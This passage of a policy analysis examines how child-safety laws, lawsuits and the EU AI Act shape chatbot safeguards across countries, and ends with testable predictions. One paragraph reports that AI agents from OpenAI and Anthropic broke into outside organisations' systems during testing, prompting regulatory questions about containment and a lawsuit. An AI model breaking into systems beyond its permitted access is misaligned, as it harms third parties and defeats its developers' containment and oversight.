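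xAI faces claims too. Vergnolle cites accusations that it trained Grok on child sexual abuse material and left out guardrails that are standard in the industry. When SpaceX, which owns xAI, prepared to sell shares to the public, it put the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). That is nearly four times the EU's fine on X. The estimate isn't limited to claims about children, but it gives a rare idea of how a company weighs these risks. It doesn't show that the risks have worked as a deterrent. In June, sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still available on Grok's website.

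### Challenges to state laws

American trade groups often try to block state laws before they take effect. Courts have been most sympathetic to states when the law concerns pornography. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, in June 2025, the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring age checks on sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Court applied a fairly lenient test because it considered the burden on adults incidental. A state that requires age checks for sexually explicit chat can rely on this decision, though a chatbot that mostly helps with homework is quite different from a pornography site.

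US courts have been less willing to uphold rules about other kinds of speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children because minors also have free speech rights. In August 2024 a federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled against part of California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a law modelled on Britain's Children's Code. The Act required companies to report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it compelled companies to give opinions on a contested subject and to act as censors for the state.

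This is a problem for accountability rules such as California's new chatbot law, which also requires companies to assess risks to children. The state could argue that the assessments cover a product's design rather than lawful content, but a risk such as "severe psychological harm" comes largely from what a chatbot writes.

In September 2025, however, the same appeals court let most of a Californian law against addictive feeds stand, blocking only a rule on showing children how many likes a post had. It declined to rule on the law's age checks because they don't begin until January 2027. The US Supreme Court let a Mississippi law requiring age checks on social media take effect in August 2025 while the case continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

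Age checks in app stores met more resistance in Texas. In December 2025 a federal judge issued a preliminary order against a law that required stores to verify every user's age and get parents' consent for minors' downloads. He compared the law to requiring bookshops to check every customer's age at the door. The ruling matters for chatbots because such laws would supply them with age signals.

New York's relationship rules seem the most vulnerable of the new chatbot laws to a free-speech challenge. They forbid chatbots from offering minors opinions or flattering them, and a court that treated chatbot replies as speech would have to ask what justifies banning lawful praise. Judge Conway's ruling would help New York only a little, since it was tentative and other courts needn't follow it. Requiring a simple notice that the user is talking to an AI is much safer, because American courts usually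 let states make companies disclose uncontroversial facts about what they sell.

A company that expects a court to strike down a law has good reason to keep the law's requirements out of its worldwide product. It will more likely prepare a separate version that it can switch off.

### Why a lawsuit can reach further than a fine

A company fined under a child-safety law for what it did in one place can avoid future fines by changing its product there or leaving. A lawsuit over a death is harder to avoid, because the company remains liable after it leaves and a family can sue in a state with no chatbot law. Punitive damages can add to the cost, and plaintiffs can obtain internal emails that a small regulator might never see.

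A safeguard offered in only one country, unlike a fine imposed there, can also become evidence in an American product case, where the family often tries to show that a reasonable, safer design was available. Federal evidence rules usually prevent the family from using a safeguard added after the injury to prove that the earlier design was defective, so that companies can make improvements without creating evidence against themselves. But this restriction doesn't cover a safeguard that already existed. If a company protected teenagers in Sydney in March and an American teenager came to harm in June, her parents could point to the Sydney version as the safer design.

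By itself, though, fear of lawsuits only gives a company reason to extend a safeguard to the United States. Families elsewhere usually can't sue in American courts over harm that happened in their own country, and their own courts tend to award less. The large company in the second section has revenue of 1,000 and pays 5 a year for a separate version. Suppose a law requires a safeguard in a place that supplies 3% of its revenue, and fear of lawsuits leads the company to add it in the United States, which supplies another 40%. If the safeguard costs 4% of revenue, covering these two places costs 22.2, including the separate version, and covering the world costs 40, so children elsewhere don't get the safeguard. If it costs only 0.3%, covering the two places costs 6.29 and covering the world costs 3, so the company covers the world.

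Liability should therefore lead companies to adopt cheap safeguards worldwide but expensive ones only in America, unless they have another reason to extend them. Character.AI's removal of open-ended chat was expensive, yet it applied worldwide, so lawsuits don't fully explain it. A death abroad would still have damaged the company's reputation and perhaps weakened its legal defence in America.

### Whether the dates fit

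The table sets six legal events beside the change that followed.

| Event | Change | Interval | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy blocks Replika, February 2023 | Erotic role play removed | About the same time | Worldwide |
| Italy blocks ChatGPT, March 2023 | Users declare their age | 4 weeks | Italy |
| EU opens TikTok Lite case, April 2024 | Rewards suspended | 2 days | EU |
| Garcia sues Character.AI, October 2024 | Sexual chat with minors limited | Same day | Worldwide |
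| Judge lets Garcia's case proceed, May 2025 | End of open-ended chat for minors announced | 5 months | Worldwide |
| Raines sue OpenAI, August 2025 | Age prediction plan announced | 3 weeks | Worldwide, later in the EU |

All three changes that followed developments in private lawsuits were worldwide, compared with one of the three that followed regulators' actions. We would expect this if liability affects products in more countries than regulation does, but six cases chosen because they are well known can't prove much. The changes also differed in kind. Most of those that followed lawsuits were to what a chatbot would do with a minor, which are easy to make everywhere. One of the regulators' cases led to an age declaration, and another ended a rewards scheme that TikTok could withdraw from one market without changing its main app.

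The order in which Character.AI introduced its age checks is better evidence of why it did so. The company started in the United States, where families were suing it and no federal law required the checks, and introduced them in Australia only as the legal duty there approached. If the Australian code had been the main reason, Australia should have come first. But Character.AI is an American company and might have started at home anyway.

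OpenAI is a partial exception. It faced more lawsuits in America than fines in Italy, yet it required everyone in Italy, but not everyone in America, to verify their age. The lawsuits seem to have led it to improve how it treated users it believed were teenagers, but not to take the more expensive step of making every adult prove their age.

The threat of private lawsuits also depends on a company having something to lose. Character.AI's bankruptcy generally pauses private suits against it, and families with claims will have to compete with its other creditors. A companion app company with seven employees may fear an American jury no more than a fine from Ofcom. Garcia's lawyers also sued Google, perhaps because it has the money to pay damages.

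## What the record predicts for other rules on AI behaviour

Child safety is an unusually favourable subject for regulation. Strict laws on it can pass, as New York's did with its twelve banned categories, and even President Trump's order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety. By contrast, *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills on the most advanced AI models by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest bills had failed and that those that passed matched what the industry was already doing.

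The victims in child safety cases are also easy to identify, and the parents of children who died can sue. The threat of lawsuits is the most likely explanation for several of the worldwide changes. By contrast, nobody can sue over a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and someone misled by an unlabelled AI picture may never find out that it was AI-generated.

Companies can also separate children from other users, at least roughly. A teen mode doesn't change the product for paying adults, whereas a rule about copyright or cyberattacks changes it for everyone. And companies can add most safeguards for children without retraining their models, so the changes are cheap to make either worldwide or locally.

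So companies face less pressure to apply most other AI rules abroad. But some of those rules concern how a company trains or tests its model, which is much harder to vary by country.

### The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task. Under the EU's AI Act, every company that offers one must document it and have a copyright policy. Companies with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm website WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

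These duties concern the trained model and the work done on it before anyone uses it, so one risk assessment can cover users in both France and Peru.

Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, but the Act still applies to any model they offer in the EU. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found evidence that the code had influenced the substance of what companies disclose, though not how much. (The index's lead, Rishi Bommasani, was one of the code's authors.)

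The Act's effect on model safety is harder to judge. AI companies began publishing safety policies voluntarily in September 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act, and twelve had done so by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Some signatories were therefore already doing part of what the code sets out. The European Commission says it spent the year before enforcement in technical talks with companies to improve their practices, and those talks may have had more effect than the signatures.

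Enforcement has started quickly but with few people. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reported that they went to more than 30 companies. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). At the pace of the Digital Services Act cases that ended in fines, a case that began with the August requests would end between March and December 2028.

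The first serious dispute is about testing. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, and the AI Office asked both companies how they contain their models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the EU AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had sent both companies further questions, including how they had changed their security and safety practices.

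If the Commission wins this argument, the rule will be very hard to confine to Europe. OpenAI can show Italians a different sign-up page, but when it runs a test in California, it can't take precautions that protect only Europeans.

### Models and features withheld from Europe

When European law has affected how companies train models, the best-documented response has been delay. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases across the EU and Britain mainly to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially where companies had trained on personal data.

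Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, so the text of the law can't explain why the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks the likely reasons are that EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applies to language models. If so, the way regulators enforce and clarify a law affects what companies do at least as much as the text does.

Most of the delays did limited damage to European access. Europeans had to wait for the leading model of the day only once, when the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, though European developers could build on the model immediately. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, more than any other company in the data. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model in the data came late to either place.

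GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, but its data ends before the Commission could enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It also counted only late and missing releases, so if a company changed how it trained a model for everyone to satisfy Europe, and still released it on time, the data would not show the change.

Companies have also made separate versions of products for Europe. Zach Meyers's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (Centre for European Reform, 2025) gives examples from before the AI Act's main duties applied. Meta offered paid subscriptions to Facebook and Instagram as an alternative to targeted advertising only in Europe. Google changed how it listed comparison-shopping sites only in the EU, and Apple was then withholding its new AI features there. Meyers argues that companies risk their reputation if they give Europeans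 a better service and deny it to others, but that when a rule annoys customers, the risk comes from applying it elsewhere. That fits children's chatbots quite well, since teen modes spread and identity checks did not.

### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. The law also covers incident reports and protects whistleblowers. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

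SB 53 is an accountability rule and doesn't directly regulate any layer of a product that users see. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises it for requiring companies to disclose what they intend to do rather than demonstrate that they can do it.

Anthropic, which had endorsed the law, responded by publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework. TensorFeed, a technology website, reports that Anthropic did this in December 2025 and kept its older safety policy as a separate, voluntary document, and that OpenAI adopted the same arrangement in May 2026. Because a company can be fined for breaking promises in the binding document, it has a reason to promise less there than in the voluntary one.

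The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Some of the frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged it too early to assess in detail whether such laws change how companies manage risk.

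Lawsuits may matter here too, even when bereaved families aren't the ones suing. In November, California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-ins. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If the suit forces OpenAI to test models differently, the change will affect the models it releases everywhere.

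### Labels on AI-made content

Labelling rules apply to a model's output. A company can add a visible label to a picture or hide a mark in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the image. It can do either after the model has generated the picture, so it can apply labels only in the countries that require them.

China has required both kinds since September 2025. In the EU, duties on AI-generated and altered content took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). Stephenson Harwood's *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI* (2026) adds that the core transparency duties cover older systems as well as new ones.

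No one seems to have tallied companies' responses to the European duties yet. A researcher could do so with little effort by generating the same pictures from accounts in several countries and inspecting the files. This would avoid the legal problems of testing chatbots while posing as a child.

### Citing the Act and copying it

*Responsible AI in practice* (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026) provides the broadest evidence that the AI Act influences companies abroad, covering 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. A language model read the companies' public documents, analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to the results. Only 13% said they followed a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those named the AI Act. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that 47% of the companies naming the Act were headquartered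 outside the EU, and that the Foundation regards this as evidence of a Brussels effect.

Those percentages come from small numbers of companies. About 386 companies had a framework, about 205 named the Act, and about 96 of those were outside the EU, or 3% of the whole sample. Far more of the sampled companies were outside the EU than in it. At most 676 were in the EU, so at least 16% of EU companies named the Act, compared with about 4% of the others. Nearly half of the companies that named the Act can therefore be from outside the EU even if EU companies are about four times as likely to name it.

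Hajdari says at the start of the article that the foreign companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but later explains that the Act covers any organisation whose AI is used in the EU. Many of the 96 may simply be acknowledging a law that binds them. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, insists on separating this direct legal reach from the other things people call a Brussels effect.

A company can also name a law without changing its products. The Foundation records what companies write about themselves, and many in its sample are miners, utilities or property firms that mostly use other people's AI. Some of the duties they might have in mind don't apply yet, such as the duty on some users of high-risk systems to assess the systems' effect on people's rights, which starts in December 2027. In the whole sample, 12.4% reported a policy on human oversight of AI and 2.7% reported a formal register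 of their AI models. Even The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion piece that welcomes the findings, concedes that the Act's influence doesn't prove it protects anyone.

Governments have shown less interest than companies. Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA argued, apparently in 2025, that few governments had copied the Act. Peru had passed laws modelled on it, and Canada and Brazil were drafting similar ones. South Korea had adopted its language on risk and transparency but left out the heavy inspections before launch and capped fines at about €21,000. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia and others preferred lighter rules. Bologa blames the Act's complexity and the cost of complying before a company has sold anything, but she thinks a scandal could still lead governments to look for a ready-made law.

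These findings are compatible. A company in Texas cites the Act because it sells in Europe, but the Texas legislature has no such reason to copy it. The pattern was reversed for child safety, where legislatures quickly added duties that already existed elsewhere, while companies kept some of the resulting changes local.

### Five predictions

The predictions below cover 2027 and 2028. Each would need somebody to do the counting.

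| Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Companies will vary outputs by country more often than they train separate models for particular countries | The ten largest makers of chatbots and image generators adopt at least as many separately trained models to satisfy local laws as local filters, labels or feature limits |
| Small companies will leave regulated places at a higher rate than large ones | Among companies covered by a new rule, those with revenue above $1 billion withdraw whole products at least as often as those below $10 million |
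| Companies will apply the same limits on catastrophic risk to a given model everywhere | Three of the five companies in the Future of Life Institute's finding publish different limits for different places |
| Hidden marks on AI-made images will spread beyond Europe more than visible labels | Tests in Berlin and Toronto find that visible labels carry over to Toronto at least as often as hidden marks |
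| Restrictions on minors will spread beyond the places that require them more often than restrictions on all users | Companies extend both kinds equally often, or extend those on all users more |

The prediction about outputs rests on cases such as X's geo-block on pictures and the European versions of Google's and Meta's services. None of the large companies' local changes described earlier involved training a separate model. GovAI's data is only weak evidence against the prediction. Rules on training caused many of the delays and so also divided the world by country, but a late release is usually not a second model. A more serious objection is that extra training may become cheap. A company could then give its finished model a short extra round of training for each country, which would make the difference between rules on outputs and rules on training matter much less.

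Chub AI's departure from Australia, the small file-sharing services that blocked Britain, and the cost formulas all support the prediction about exits. But most of the chatbots in Reuters' Australian count took no visible steps to comply. If small companies generally stay and do nothing, a few well-publicised withdrawals could give large companies the higher exit rate. Some laws, such as SB 53, also exempt small developers. Meta's delays are weaker counter-evidence, because it held back particular models while its main services stayed open.

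The best reason to expect uniform limits on catastrophic risk is that a model that can help someone build a weapon can do so wherever the user lives. But companies had such limits before the laws existed, so uniform limits wouldn't prove that the laws' influence had spread. It would be stronger evidence if DeepSeek or Alibaba, neither of which has signed the European code, adopted its methods for models sold mainly in Asia.

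A visible label across a picture may annoy the person who made it, but a mark in the metadata bothers almost nobody. Pictures also cross borders, so a company that marks only those made in Europe will miss many that Europeans see. Siegmann and Anderljung raised the main objection to limiting labels to Europe, suggesting that removing a disclosure elsewhere might look dishonest. If companies share that worry, they will keep the visible label everywhere too.

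Restrictions on minors put less revenue at risk, and OpenAI's worldwide teen version and its Italian age check fit that reasoning. X's earlier limit on Grok's picture editing and Replika's earlier, temporary removal of erotic role play do not, because both applied to adults worldwide. More scandals like Grok's could therefore make the prediction fail, even if companies otherwise weigh costs as the formulas assume.
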